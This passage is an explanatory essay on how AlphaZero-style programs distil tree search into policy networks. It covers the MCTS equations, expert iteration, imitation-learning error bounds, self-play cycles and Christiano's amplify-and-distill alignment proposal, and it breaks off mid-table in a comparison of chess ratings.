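# Distilling tree search into policy networks: what AlphaZero-style systems show about amplify-and-distill

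## The AlphaZero training loop and the amplify-and-distill proposal

AlphaZero is a program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Two months earlier, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had presented its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which plays only Go, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Both programs combine a neural network that proposes moves immediately with a tree search that runs the network hundreds of times to look ahead before choosing a move. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to propose the search's choices directly. The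 improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Paul Christiano (2017) connected this cycle with his proposal for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. The proposal, now called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), starts from a system that people already trust. Amplification gives the system more time to compute, so that it produces better answers than it could give at once. Distillation then trains a fast system to give those better answers directly, and the fast system becomes the starting point for the next round. The proposal works only if the fast system keeps the qualities that made the slow one worth copying. Game programs are a good place to study that condition because researchers can compare the outputs of the network and the search on the same position.

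### A few rules of Go

Much of the evidence comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures the chain and removes it from the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

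A group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even by moving first, and dead if its owner cannot save it against correct play. Groups usually live by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture such a group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in one while the other is open has no liberties. Dead groups often remain on the board because neither side gains by playing more moves there, and human players agree at the end which stones to remove. Self-play has no such agreement, so AlphaGo Zero's training games used the formal Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive.

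Silver and colleagues remark that liberties suit networks that process a board through small overlapping windows, because liberties are defined by neighbouring points. Whether a long chain lives depends on less local information, because its liberties can lie anywhere along its length. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although Silver and colleagues note that they are among the first things humans learn. The cyclic attack, which defeats otherwise superhuman Go programs, involves a chain that closes into a ring.

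### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each use one neural network that takes a position and returns a pair (p, v). The output p assigns a probability to every possible move, which in Go means 362 numbers, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used two separate networks, a policy network for p and a value network for v, and people still use those names even where the two share most of their layers.

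A policy network can play on its own by taking its most probable move, with no lookahead. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) supplies the lookahead. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, contrasts it with the older minimax approach to game programs, which tries to cover every move because a harmless-looking one may conceal a deep attack. MCTS, which dates from 2006, samples moves and deliberately leaves many out. In AlphaGo Zero's version a search is a fixed number of simulations, and each simulation goes through these steps:

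1. Start from the current position (the root). At each position already in the tree, take the move with the highest selection score.
2. On arriving at a position outside the tree, add it and run the network on it once. This gives a prior probability P for each of its moves and a value v for the position.
3. Go back along the path to the root. For every move on it, add one to the visit count n and update Q, the average of all the values found below that move, counted from the side of the player who made it.

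The selection score of a move a is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position and c is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. Q(a) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The remaining term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as n(a) grows.

An invented example shows how the two parts combine. The network gives three legal moves, A, B and C, prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1.5. After 100 visits, the search has tried the moves 60, 25 and 15 times and found average values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.22. The bonuses are then about 0.15, 0.17 and 0.09, which brings the scores to 0.25, 0.24 and 0.31. The next simulation therefore goes to C, even though it has the lowest prior. If the averages stay the same, C keeps receiving most of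 the visits until its bonus is close to zero. After 800 visits, split 200, 80 and 520, all three scores are about 0.23. Move A still has a quarter of the visits because its high prior partly offsets its lower average value. The visit counts are thus a compromise between the network's priors and the values found by the search.

Silver and colleagues suggest that errors in the network's value estimate v tend to cancel when MCTS averages over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest error up to the root. Errors can cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low. If the network misjudges a whole family of similar positions in the same way, averaging over more of them does not remove the error.

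### From visit counts to a training target

When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities by taking shares:

π(a) = n(a) / N

In the example, π is (0.25, 0.10, 0.65). AlphaGo Zero's formula raises each visit count to the power 1/τ before dividing by their sum, where τ is a "temperature". At τ = 1 this gives the plain shares, and as τ approaches zero it puts all the probability on the most visited move. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each game at τ = 1 so that the games would differ, and after that it took the most visited move.

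Each position from a finished game goes into the training data with two labels, the search probabilities π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. AlphaZero, which also has to deal with chess and shogi, adds 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared error pulls the value output towards the game's result. The sum is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, and it pulls the policy output towards π.

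For the three moves above, the cross-entropy before training is −(0.25 ln 0.6 + 0.10 ln 0.3 + 0.65 ln 0.1), or 0.128 + 0.120 + 1.497 = 1.745. Most of it comes from C, to which the search gave a probability of 0.65 and the network only 0.1. If the network matched the search exactly, the cross-entropy would still be 0.857, because the target itself spreads its probability over several moves. The difference, 0.888, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the disagreement between network and search. The raw loss is therefore a poor measure of how well the network copies the search unless this minimum is subtracted. One training step on the position would raise the network's internal score for C and lower the scores for A and B, in proportion to the gaps of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20 between π and p. If the value output had been 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error would add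 (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 to the loss.

However, AlphaGo Zero had to use one set of parameters for every position, and it trained them on batches of 2,048 positions drawn at random from its latest 500,000 games. Silver and colleagues describe this training step as projecting the search's policy back into the set of functions that the network can represent. The network does not retain the parts of that policy that it cannot represent or has not had enough examples to learn.

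Searching takes far more computation than training a network to imitate the search. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations for every move. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move, and DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (chips built for neural networks) to generate self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Distillation is useful in practice because the trained network approximates in one evaluation what the search needed hundreds of evaluations to find.

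### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at the same loop from a different direction, as an extension of imitation learning. In imitation learning a program, the apprentice, learns to reproduce the decisions of an expert. The expert normally stays as it is, which limits how good the apprentice can become. Anthony and colleagues let the apprentice improve the expert, and called the method expert iteration. It runs as follows:

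1. Begin with an initial apprentice policy, and build an expert from it: a tree search that uses the apprentice for guidance.
2. Let the apprentice play against itself, and collect a set of positions from its games.
3. Run the expert on each of these positions and record its decision as a target.
4. Train a new apprentice to predict the targets.
5. Build a new expert around the new apprentice, and return to step 2.

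The apprentice is trained to generalise the expert's results from individual positions to positions the expert has not searched. A round's progress depends on how far the expert is ahead of the old apprentice and on how much of that lead the new apprentice learns, since the next round can build only on what the new apprentice has learned.

Anthony and colleagues also compared two targets for step 4. The first is the move that the search chose. In the example, this target gives C probability 1, and the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.303 regardless of how the other visits were distributed. The second is the set of visit shares, as in AlphaGo Zero. Visit shares penalise the apprentice less for confusing two moves that the search visited about equally often. They also preserve some information about moves that the expert did not play, which the next search needs for its priors. In Hex, the connection game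 used in these experiments, networks trained on visit shares were the stronger players.

The two groups worked independently. The first version of the expert iteration paper came out after DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it was published. In an appendix, Anthony and colleagues describe how the methods differ, and three of the differences affect what the network copies.

A move with a prior near zero gets almost no exploration bonus, so the search may never look at it, and the network is then trained again to give it a low probability. AlphaGo Zero guards against this by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 75% on the network's probability and 25% on the noise. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the noise happens to put 0.8 on it, the move gets a prior of about 0.2 for that search. Instead of adding noise, expert iteration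 uses an exploration term in its selection formula that forces at least one visit to every move at the root.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it to generate training games. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. Anthony and colleagues found this kind of test unnecessary in Hex, and it needed more computation than their budget allowed. AlphaZero dropped the test as well. It keeps a single network, updates it continually, and always generates games with the latest parameters.

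AlphaGo Zero's value network learns from the results of games in which the search chose every move, so it estimates who wins when the search plays both sides. Anthony and colleagues didn't have enough computation to generate that many searched games, so they used results from games between apprentices, which take little computation to play but are a less accurate guide to the expert's results. By their estimate, AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training as their system did.

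The other differences between AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero follow from AlphaZero's wider range of games. AlphaZero predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. AlphaGo Zero also rotated and reflected positions, both to create more training examples and to vary the positions it evaluated during search. AlphaZero does not, because this method depends on the symmetry of the Go board.

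### Christiano's version of the loop

Christiano posted his essay on 19 October 2017, the day *Nature* published *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. His summary of AlphaGo Zero barely mentions Go. The program trains p to predict what the search will eventually decide, so that p can bypass the computationally intensive search. As p improves, the search also gets stronger, so p's training target keeps changing.

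His own scheme replaces p with a general "weak policy" A, which predicts what the system will eventually decide to do in a given situation. As in AlphaGo Zero, the system does not act on A's first answer. It calls A many times and combines the results into a better judgement, and training teaches A to produce that judgement directly. If A answers questions, for example, one call might break a hard question into parts, further calls answer the parts, and a last one puts the answers together. In the usual account of IDA a human being directs this work. Writing H for the human, each round computes

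A(next) = Distill(Amplify(H, A))

where Amplify(H, A) stands for the person working with many copies of A as assistants.

| | Expert iteration | AlphaGo Zero | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Apprentice | The network, giving p and v | Weak policy A |
| Slow process | Expert: a search that uses the apprentice | MCTS guided by p and v | Many calls to A, directed by a person |
| Source of improvement | Lookahead | Lookahead | Splitting up questions, thinking longer |
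| Copying step | Imitation learning | Training on visit shares and game results | Distillation |

AlphaGo Zero does not use rollouts, contrary to Christiano's essay, which describes its amplification step as MCTS plus a rollout to see who wins. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, define rollouts as fast, random games that some Go programs play out from a position to predict the winner. The original AlphaGo used them, as did the expert in Anthony, Tian and Barber's experiments. AlphaGo Zero's simulations stop at the first new position and use the value network's estimate of it, unless the game has ended, in which case the rules determine the result.

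The parallel still holds after this correction, but the search gets its evidence somewhat differently. Rollouts would give every simulation some evidence from outside the network, even if it was noisy. Without them, the search relies on the network it is supposed to improve for nearly all its judgements. Outside evidence comes mainly from z, the results of finished games, which reach the network only during training and only for the kinds of position that occur in self-play. IDA has nothing quite like z, since there are no rules for determining whether a piece of advice was good, and a reply under Christiano's essay acknowledges that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this respect.

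Christiano was interested in the form of AlphaGo Zero's training method, and did not claim that the system is aligned in any interesting sense. A standard reinforcement learner maximises a reward, and nobody knows how to write down a reward that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero instead repeatedly applies an improvement step to a policy, moving towards a policy that the step no longer changes. If someone could find an improvement step that keeps a policy aligned, the same procedure might produce a policy that is both powerful and aligned. Christiano wrote that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a well-intentioned policy think longer might.

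That argument mostly concerns amplification. A commenter on the essay objected that, in the distillation step, ordinary supervised learning offers no assurance that the new A is safe. Making that step safe seemed to the commenter to be the hardest part of the approach. The reply cited a separate post on techniques for optimising worst-case performance.

### Fidelity on average and in the worst case

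A network can copy the search well on average but poorly in the worst case. Fidelity on average means that the network and the search agree closely over the positions that normally arise. One can measure it by computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and p, as in the three-move example, and averaging it over positions from self-play. The training loss measures only this kind of fidelity, because a position that never turns up in the games adds nothing to the loss, however badly the network handles it.

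Worst-case fidelity means that the network's disagreement with the search stays small in every possible position, including those an opponent might create on purpose. The two standards can differ widely. A network might copy the search perfectly except in one position out of 10,000, where it throws away a won game. In an ordinary game where it makes 100 moves, it would have about a 1% chance of meeting such a position, so its results would barely suffer. But an opponent who knew how to steer the game into one of these positions could win every time.

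Average performance is often what matters for a Go program, since one that wins 99% of its games is very good. Alignment also depends on rare cases, because a system that behaves as its trusted predecessor would have in all but a few situations may still do great harm in those few. The situations it meets once people rely on it will also occur with different frequencies than in training. In IDA, each distilled model becomes part of the next slow process, so an unnoticed error can spread.

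When the network plays a bad move, either the copying failed or the search would have chosen the same move. Distinguishing these cases requires running a search on that position, preferably with many more visits than were used in training. Even then, the search is not a fully independent check, because it uses priors and values from the network being tested.

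## What theory guarantees about improving a policy and copying the improvement

Results on policy iteration apply to the search half of AlphaZero's loop, and results on imitation learning apply to the copying half. Both sets of results depend on assumptions that a Go program only partly meets.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration is a classical method for finding the best policy in a decision problem. It alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation computes the value of every position, assuming the current policy makes all later moves. Improvement then changes the policy to take the highest-value move in each position.

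The new policy is at least as good as the old one. Suppose a player follows the new policy for one move and the old policy afterwards. This does no worse than following the old policy throughout, because the new policy picks the move with the highest value when the old policy is followed afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the second move, the third, and so on to the end of the game. When no position offers a better move, the policy is optimal. The argument requires correct values for every position and a fixed environment, which in a two-player game means an opponent who does not change.

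AlphaZero approximates evaluation by training the value network on game results, and improvement by searching. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) describes expert iteration as approximate policy iteration in which the improvement step looks several moves ahead instead of one. With approximate values, the guarantee is conditional; according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are sufficiently accurate under the current policy. For single-player decision problems, *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that policy iteration converges even when the values come from played-out trajectories, provided that the improvement step looks far enough ahead.

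### What the visit counts approximate

DeepMind's engineers designed AlphaZero's move-selection formula by hand, without deriving it from a stated objective. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found an objective that it approximately maximises. Let P be the network's prior probabilities at a position, Q(a) the search's value for move a, and k the number of legal moves. Among all possible policies y, the visit shares approximate the one that maximises

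Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

where KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / y(a)) and λ = c√N / (k + N). The sum on the left is the expected value of a move drawn from y. The Kullback–Leibler term penalises y for moving away from the prior, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The exact solution is

y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

As the number of visits N grows, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the solution depends less on the prior and more on the search's values. The three-move example from the previous section shows the effect. The priors were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the values were 0.10, 0.07 and 0.22, and c was 1.5. If the values stay fixed, the exact solutions are:

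| Visits N | λ | Move A | Move B | Move C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | – | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.146 | 0.507 | 0.216 | 0.278 | 0.127 |
| 800 | 0.053 | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.652 | 0.175 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.074 | 0.030 | 0.896 | 0.207 |

At 800 visits, the solution almost exactly matches that example's visit shares of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. Grill and colleagues prove two properties that explain the match. Each simulation goes to the move where an extra visit would raise the objective fastest, and that move's current share is never above its share in the exact solution. The search therefore keeps adding visits where the shares fall short of the solution.

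Visit shares match the exact solution less closely when visits are few. After 100 visits in the example, move C had a share of 0.15, although the exact solution gives it 0.278. If the exact solution stayed constant during the search, the largest gap for any move would be at most (k − 1) / (k + N). With three moves and 800 visits, this limit is 0.0025. With Go's 362 moves and 800 visits, it is 0.31, which rules out very little. The exact solution also changes during a real search, because each simulation can change the values.

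### When a short search makes the policy worse

Grill and colleagues give three reasons why visit counts make a poor training target after a short search. When the search finds a strong continuation, it may need many more simulations before the visit shares reflect it. The shares are also ratios of whole numbers, so five simulations can produce only a few distinct policies. Finally, the search provides no new information about a move it never visited.

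They tested the effect with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of using its rules. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, they replaced the visit shares with the exact solution. With five simulations per move, the modified program did much better, mostly from using the exact solution as the training target. With 50 simulations, changing the target made no noticeable difference.

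A short search can choose worse moves than the network would have chosen alone. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. The network assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a move drawn from the network has an expected value of 0.2. Suppose the search has two simulations and uses them on the two most probable moves. It then plays one of those moves, which lowers the expected value to 0, and a network that copied this choice would become less likely to play the only good move. The random noise that AlphaZero adds at the root sometimes brings in the third move, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement, since noise can also worsen a policy that was already optimal.

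Their repair, used in the programs Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, draws the candidate moves at random in a particular way:

1. For each move, draw a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and add it to ln P(a). The move with the highest sum is then an exact random draw from the network's policy.
2. Take the n moves with the highest sums, and visit each of them to find its value Q(a).
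3. Among these n moves, play the one with the highest g(a) + ln P(a) + σ(Q(a)), where σ is any increasing function.

Without the σ term, step 3 would play the move the network would have played. Adding σ can change the choice only to a move whose value is at least as high. This holds for every set of random numbers, so it also holds on average. In the three-move example, the good move is among the two candidates with probability 0.486. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.486.

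Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. They give each unvisited move the network's average value for the position, then raise or lower every move's probability according to its value. In the example, suppose the search visited the first two moves and found them worth 0. The third move gets the average, 0.2. With σ(Q) = 5Q, the target becomes 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40. The good move's probability doubles, although the search never visited it, because the other moves were worse than average.

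A good training target can be unsafe to play from. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that this kind of target can put much of its probability on moves the search has not visited, which is dangerous in games where one bad move loses immediately. Its method trains the network on the full target but plays only visited moves.

On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, whereas Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On the full-size board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero was at least as strong as MuZero. Gumbel MuZero's changes therefore matter most when the search runs few simulations relative to the number of legal moves. Its guarantee of policy improvement assumes correct move values, but a network only estimates them.

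### Fixed points

A policy is a fixed point of the loop if a search guided by it returns the same policy, so training no longer changes it. In the formula from Grill and colleagues, the solution equals the prior only if α − Q(a) is the same for every move with a positive prior, which means the search's estimated values for these moves must be equal. Otherwise, training keeps shifting probability towards the moves with higher values until the others have almost none.

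The values in this condition come from the value network and may be wrong. Suppose move A loses against correct play and move B wins, but the value network returns about 0.8 for the positions the search reaches after A and 0.1 for those after B. The search concentrates on A, so training raises A's prior, and the next search spends even more simulations on A. Eventually the divergence between the policy network and the search is close to zero, and both choose the losing move. Distillation has accurately copied a search that was wrong. A longer search helps only if it reaches positions that the value network evaluates correctly or the end of the game.

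The results of finished games can correct such an error only if self-play exposes it. If the opponent finds the refutation of A, the player who chose A loses, and training lowers the network's value estimates for the positions after A. But both players use the same network, so they tend to overlook the same moves. If the opponent overlooks the refutation, the player who chose A wins and training reinforces the error.

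Suppose the opponent finds the refutation once in a million games. Even if all 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run had reached the position after A, the refutation would have appeared about five times, and the average result for the player who chose A would have been 0.999998. A value network that learned this average would be almost exactly right about self-play but completely wrong about a game against someone who knows the refutation.

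*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compares a version of AlphaZero with a simpler method, approximate value iteration, on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. Solvers can determine the correct result of any position in these games, so the learned values can be checked. AlphaZero trains its values on the results of whole self-play games, while approximate value iteration trains each position's value towards that of the best next position. The simpler method learned substantially more accurate values. The two methods also select moves differently during training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the training target.

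Agreement between search and network is therefore weak evidence of correct play. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues compared the two during a training run in 9×9 Hex, using Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of ten to one. With 800 simulations per move, MCTS was 481 points stronger than the network alone early in training, 244 points stronger about halfway through and 171 points stronger at the end. The lead should shrink as the loop approaches a fixed point, whether that point is perfect play or an error that the search and the network share.

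### Copying errors over a whole game

How much damage copying errors can do over a whole game depends on which positions the error rate describes. Suppose first that a network trains on positions from the expert's own games and chooses a different move from the expert in a fraction ε of such positions. When the network plays alone, its first different move may lead to positions unlike any in its training data, where ε does not measure its error rate. In the worst case, every remaining move is wrong. A game of T moves gives the network T chances to leave the expert's path, and leaving it can lead to up to T wrong moves, so the expected number of wrong moves is at most of order εT².

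DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects training positions from the network's own play. The expert labels the positions that the network reached, and the network trains again on all the positions collected so far. After several rounds, ε is the network's error rate on positions it reaches itself. The expected number of wrong moves is then of order εT, as long as the expert could recover from each error.

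For ε = 0.001 and T = 250, the bounds are

- 0.001 × 250² = 62.5 wrong moves when the network trains on the expert's positions
- 0.001 × 250 = 0.25 wrong moves with DAgger

up to constant factors. Even the lower figure isn't negligible if a single error can lose the game. If errors are independent, about 22% of games contain at least one.

AlphaZero's training positions come from games in which the search chose the moves, so the εT² bound covers the case where the network then plays without search. In their Hex experiments with expert iteration, Anthony and colleagues instead took positions from the apprentice's games. They note that the version of their method that keeps all earlier data would be the same as DAgger if the expert never improved. With a fixed expert, adding three batches of 100,000 positions from the apprentice's own games raised the apprentice's strength by 120 Elo, though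 part of that gain may come simply from having four times as much data.

The Hex experiments also show how pessimistic these bounds can be. After the first 100,000 positions, the network failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time, which would make both bounds useless. Yet after the extra batches it was about as strong as the search it copied. Many of the disagreements must have been harmless, but the bounds give an equally good alternative move the same weight as a blunder.

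Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, analysed improvement and copying together, for a single player who alternates between a fast policy and a slower planner. In simplified notation, each round improves the fast policy by at least

Δ + G / (1 − γ) − b·m / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the planner's lead over the old fast policy, and G is the average gain per move of the new fast policy over the planner, measured on the old policy's positions. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The last term is a penalty, in which b limits how far the fast policy may change in one round and m is the largest difference that one move can make. If the network copies the planner exactly, G is zero and the whole lead can carry over, minus the penalty. But with γ = 0.99 the penalty is 10,000·b·m, so the guarantee requires very small steps. AlphaZero's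 training loss has no such limit on how far the policy may change.

### Positions that training almost never contains

Both imitation bounds average over the positions that occur in particular games. An opponent who plays differently produces other positions, and neither bound limits the error rate on those positions.

The training loss, too, measures only average fidelity. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, write the expected policy loss as a sum over positions,

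L = Σ w(s) · ℓ(s)

where ℓ(s) is the cross-entropy between search and network in position s, and w(s) is the fraction of the training data that consists of that position.

Suppose one class of positions makes up a millionth of the training data. In each of them, the search puts all its probability on one saving move, and the network gives that move a probability of 0.0001. The divergence there is −ln 0.0001, or about 9.2. If the divergence averages 0.05 elsewhere, these positions raise the overall average to 0.0500092, an increase of about 0.02%. With batches of 2,048 positions, one of them would appear about every 488 batches. A test on 100,000 random positions would have a 90% chance of containing none.

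The imitation bounds hardly change either. Total failure on this class adds at most 0.000001 to ε, which raises the DAgger figure from 0.25 to 0.25025. But if an opponent can force one such position in every game of 250 moves, the class makes up 0.4% of positions instead of 0.0001%, and the network loses every game.

Convergence theorems for these loops contain this ratio. Sun and colleagues bound how far their loop's result is from optimal play when the loop stops making progress. The bound includes the largest ratio, over all positions, between how often optimal play visits a position and how often games start from it. Go games normally start from an empty board, so every other position has a starting frequency of zero. This makes the ratio infinite, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which analyzes a variant of AlphaGo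 Zero, also relies on a limit of this kind, called a concentrability coefficient.

A training run can seek out positions where the copy is poor. Soemers and colleagues trained an exploratory policy to steer self-play towards positions where the copy differed strongly from the search. They tried this and two other changes to the training data in fourteen board games. Some games showed large improvements early in training, but the average improvement was small. The exploratory policy also has to find a disagreement before training can correct it, and it gives no bound for positions it misses.

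### Self-play against a changing opponent

An unexploitable policy does at least as well as perfect play guarantees, even against an opponent who knows the policy completely. In a finite game like chess or Go, where players alternate and see the whole board, an idealised learner can find such a policy by value iteration. It starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly replaces each position's value with that of its best move, computed from the current values of the next positions. After n passes, the values are correct for every position at most n moves from the end. As Boige and colleagues note, a game that lasts at most h moves therefore needs at most h passes. Each pass must update every position, which is impossible in Go, and a version that learns from samples improves its values only for the kinds of position in its data.

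Policy iteration is less dependable when both players change at once. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) covers games in which the players move simultaneously, with alternating moves as a special case. The simplest extension of policy iteration to these games dates from 1969, and researchers knew by 1978 that it does not always converge. Winnicki and Srikant proved that it converges exponentially fast if the improvement step uses lookahead. This is encouraging for AlphaZero, whose improvement step is a search, but their exact result assumes a lookahead that considers every move, and MCTS leaves many out. When a fitted function replaces the exact values, their theorem guarantees a result only up to an approximation error.

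The argument for ordinary self-play is weaker still, because it shows improvement only against the previous version. That is enough if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. A program that always plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then beats paper with scissors, and then returns to rock. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, even though the cycle produces no lasting improvement. Fictitious play avoids this by responding to the average of all past versions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. AlphaZero trains against its latest version instead.

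Unlike rock-paper-scissors, Go has an unexploitable policy that needs no randomness. Imperfect Go players can still form a cycle if each has a weakness that only one of the others exploits, as attacks on the program KataGo have shown.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) argues that cycles become less common as play gets stronger. It compares a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of non-transitivity at that strength. The top is widest among middling strategies and narrows towards the best ones. If Go has this shape, a program that keeps improving should eventually reach a level where few cycles remain.

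But their claim compares strategies of similar strength. An opponent that exploits one blind spot may lose to almost everyone else, which would put it far below its victim on the spinning top. The victim's overall strength would barely reflect the blind spot if other opponents rarely found it. A program can therefore be close to the narrow end and still lose every game to an opponent trained to beat it.

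## How much playing strength passes from search to network

If a network has copied a search well, it should play almost as well as the search does. Researchers test this by letting the network play without search and comparing Elo ratings. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 50 points gives 57%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%.

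The gap in playing strength between the network and search depends on which search the network plays against. A match against the search that produced the training targets measures how well the network copied it. A longer search, or one that uses the finished network, also benefits from lookahead that was not in the training targets.

### Copying a fixed search in Hex

Anthony and colleagues first trained networks to copy a fixed search, a plain MCTS for 9×9 Hex that ran 10,000 simulations per move with random rollouts and no network. They trained one network to predict the search's chosen move and another to predict its visit shares, both from 100,000 positions. The network trained on visit shares was slightly worse at predicting the search's move, with an error rate of 47.7% compared with 47.0%, but it was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger.

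These two copies would have ranked equal on prediction accuracy, or the weaker one slightly ahead. The stronger network made about as many errors, but they probably hurt its play less.

After training on three more batches of positions from its own games (the DAgger procedure), this network won 87 of 162 games against the search, or 54%. That is a lead of about 26 Elo, with a 95% interval from roughly −28 to +81. The match was too short to show which player was stronger, but a single network evaluation had on average become about as good as 10,000 simulations. By contrast, Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Atari games in which a network trained on 800,000 MCTS moves still fell well short of the search.

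The gap reopened once the search could use the network. With the same number of simulations, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, a lead of about 600 Elo. Evaluating the network made the guided search take twice as long, but the extra time explains little of the difference, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%, or about 42 Elo.

In longer runs of expert iteration, the fast apprentice network came to comfortably beat the slow search experts it had learned from earlier in training. In the later Hex run described above, however, the current search kept a lead of 171 points over the network to the end.

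### When better prediction gives weaker play

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess program from random play in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics cards. Braun ran many of the smaller experiments behind the program only once, but in two of them prediction quality and playing strength conflicted more than in the Hex result.

In one experiment, a learned controller set how many simulations each training position got, giving more to positions where a short search was likely to differ from a deep one. With nearly the same average amount of search, it achieved about 23% of the possible reduction in divergence from the deep search's policy. The training targets therefore approximated a deep search more closely, but programs trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker than the ordinary version.

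More than a third of the positions received only about 36% of the normal search budget. Braun suggests that the targets from these positions taught the network little. A short search in such positions mostly repeats the network's existing preferences, so the target can be accurate and still contain nothing new.

In the other case, Braun's program replaced a small network with a larger one during training when the larger network's training loss was low enough. It once promoted a network about 270 Elo weaker than the one in use. The larger network's loss was lower partly because it had trained for longer on the same stored positions. Braun changed the rule so that a new network had to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches against the current one.

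### The network alone and the full program

The best-known comparison comes from AlphaGo Zero's longer, 40-day training run. Silver and colleagues entered the raw network in a tournament in which the complete programs had five seconds per move. The raw network was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185. This 2,130-point difference corresponds to expected odds of about 200,000 to one. No practical match could measure such odds directly, so the estimate relies on games against opponents of intermediate strength.

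Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was still a strong player. Its rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and 684 points below that of AlphaGo Lee, which defeated the world-class professional Lee Sedol. With search, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 (DeepMind, 2017). KataGo, a later open-source Go program, is also superhuman with search but not without it.

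AlphaGo Zero's gap combines two effects. Five seconds allowed more simulations than the 1,600 per move used in training, so some of the 2,130 points come from lookahead that was never part of the target. Braun's ratings at several search budgets help to separate the effects. They come from 100-game matches against the chess engine Stockfish 13 at fixed settings:

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
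|---|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
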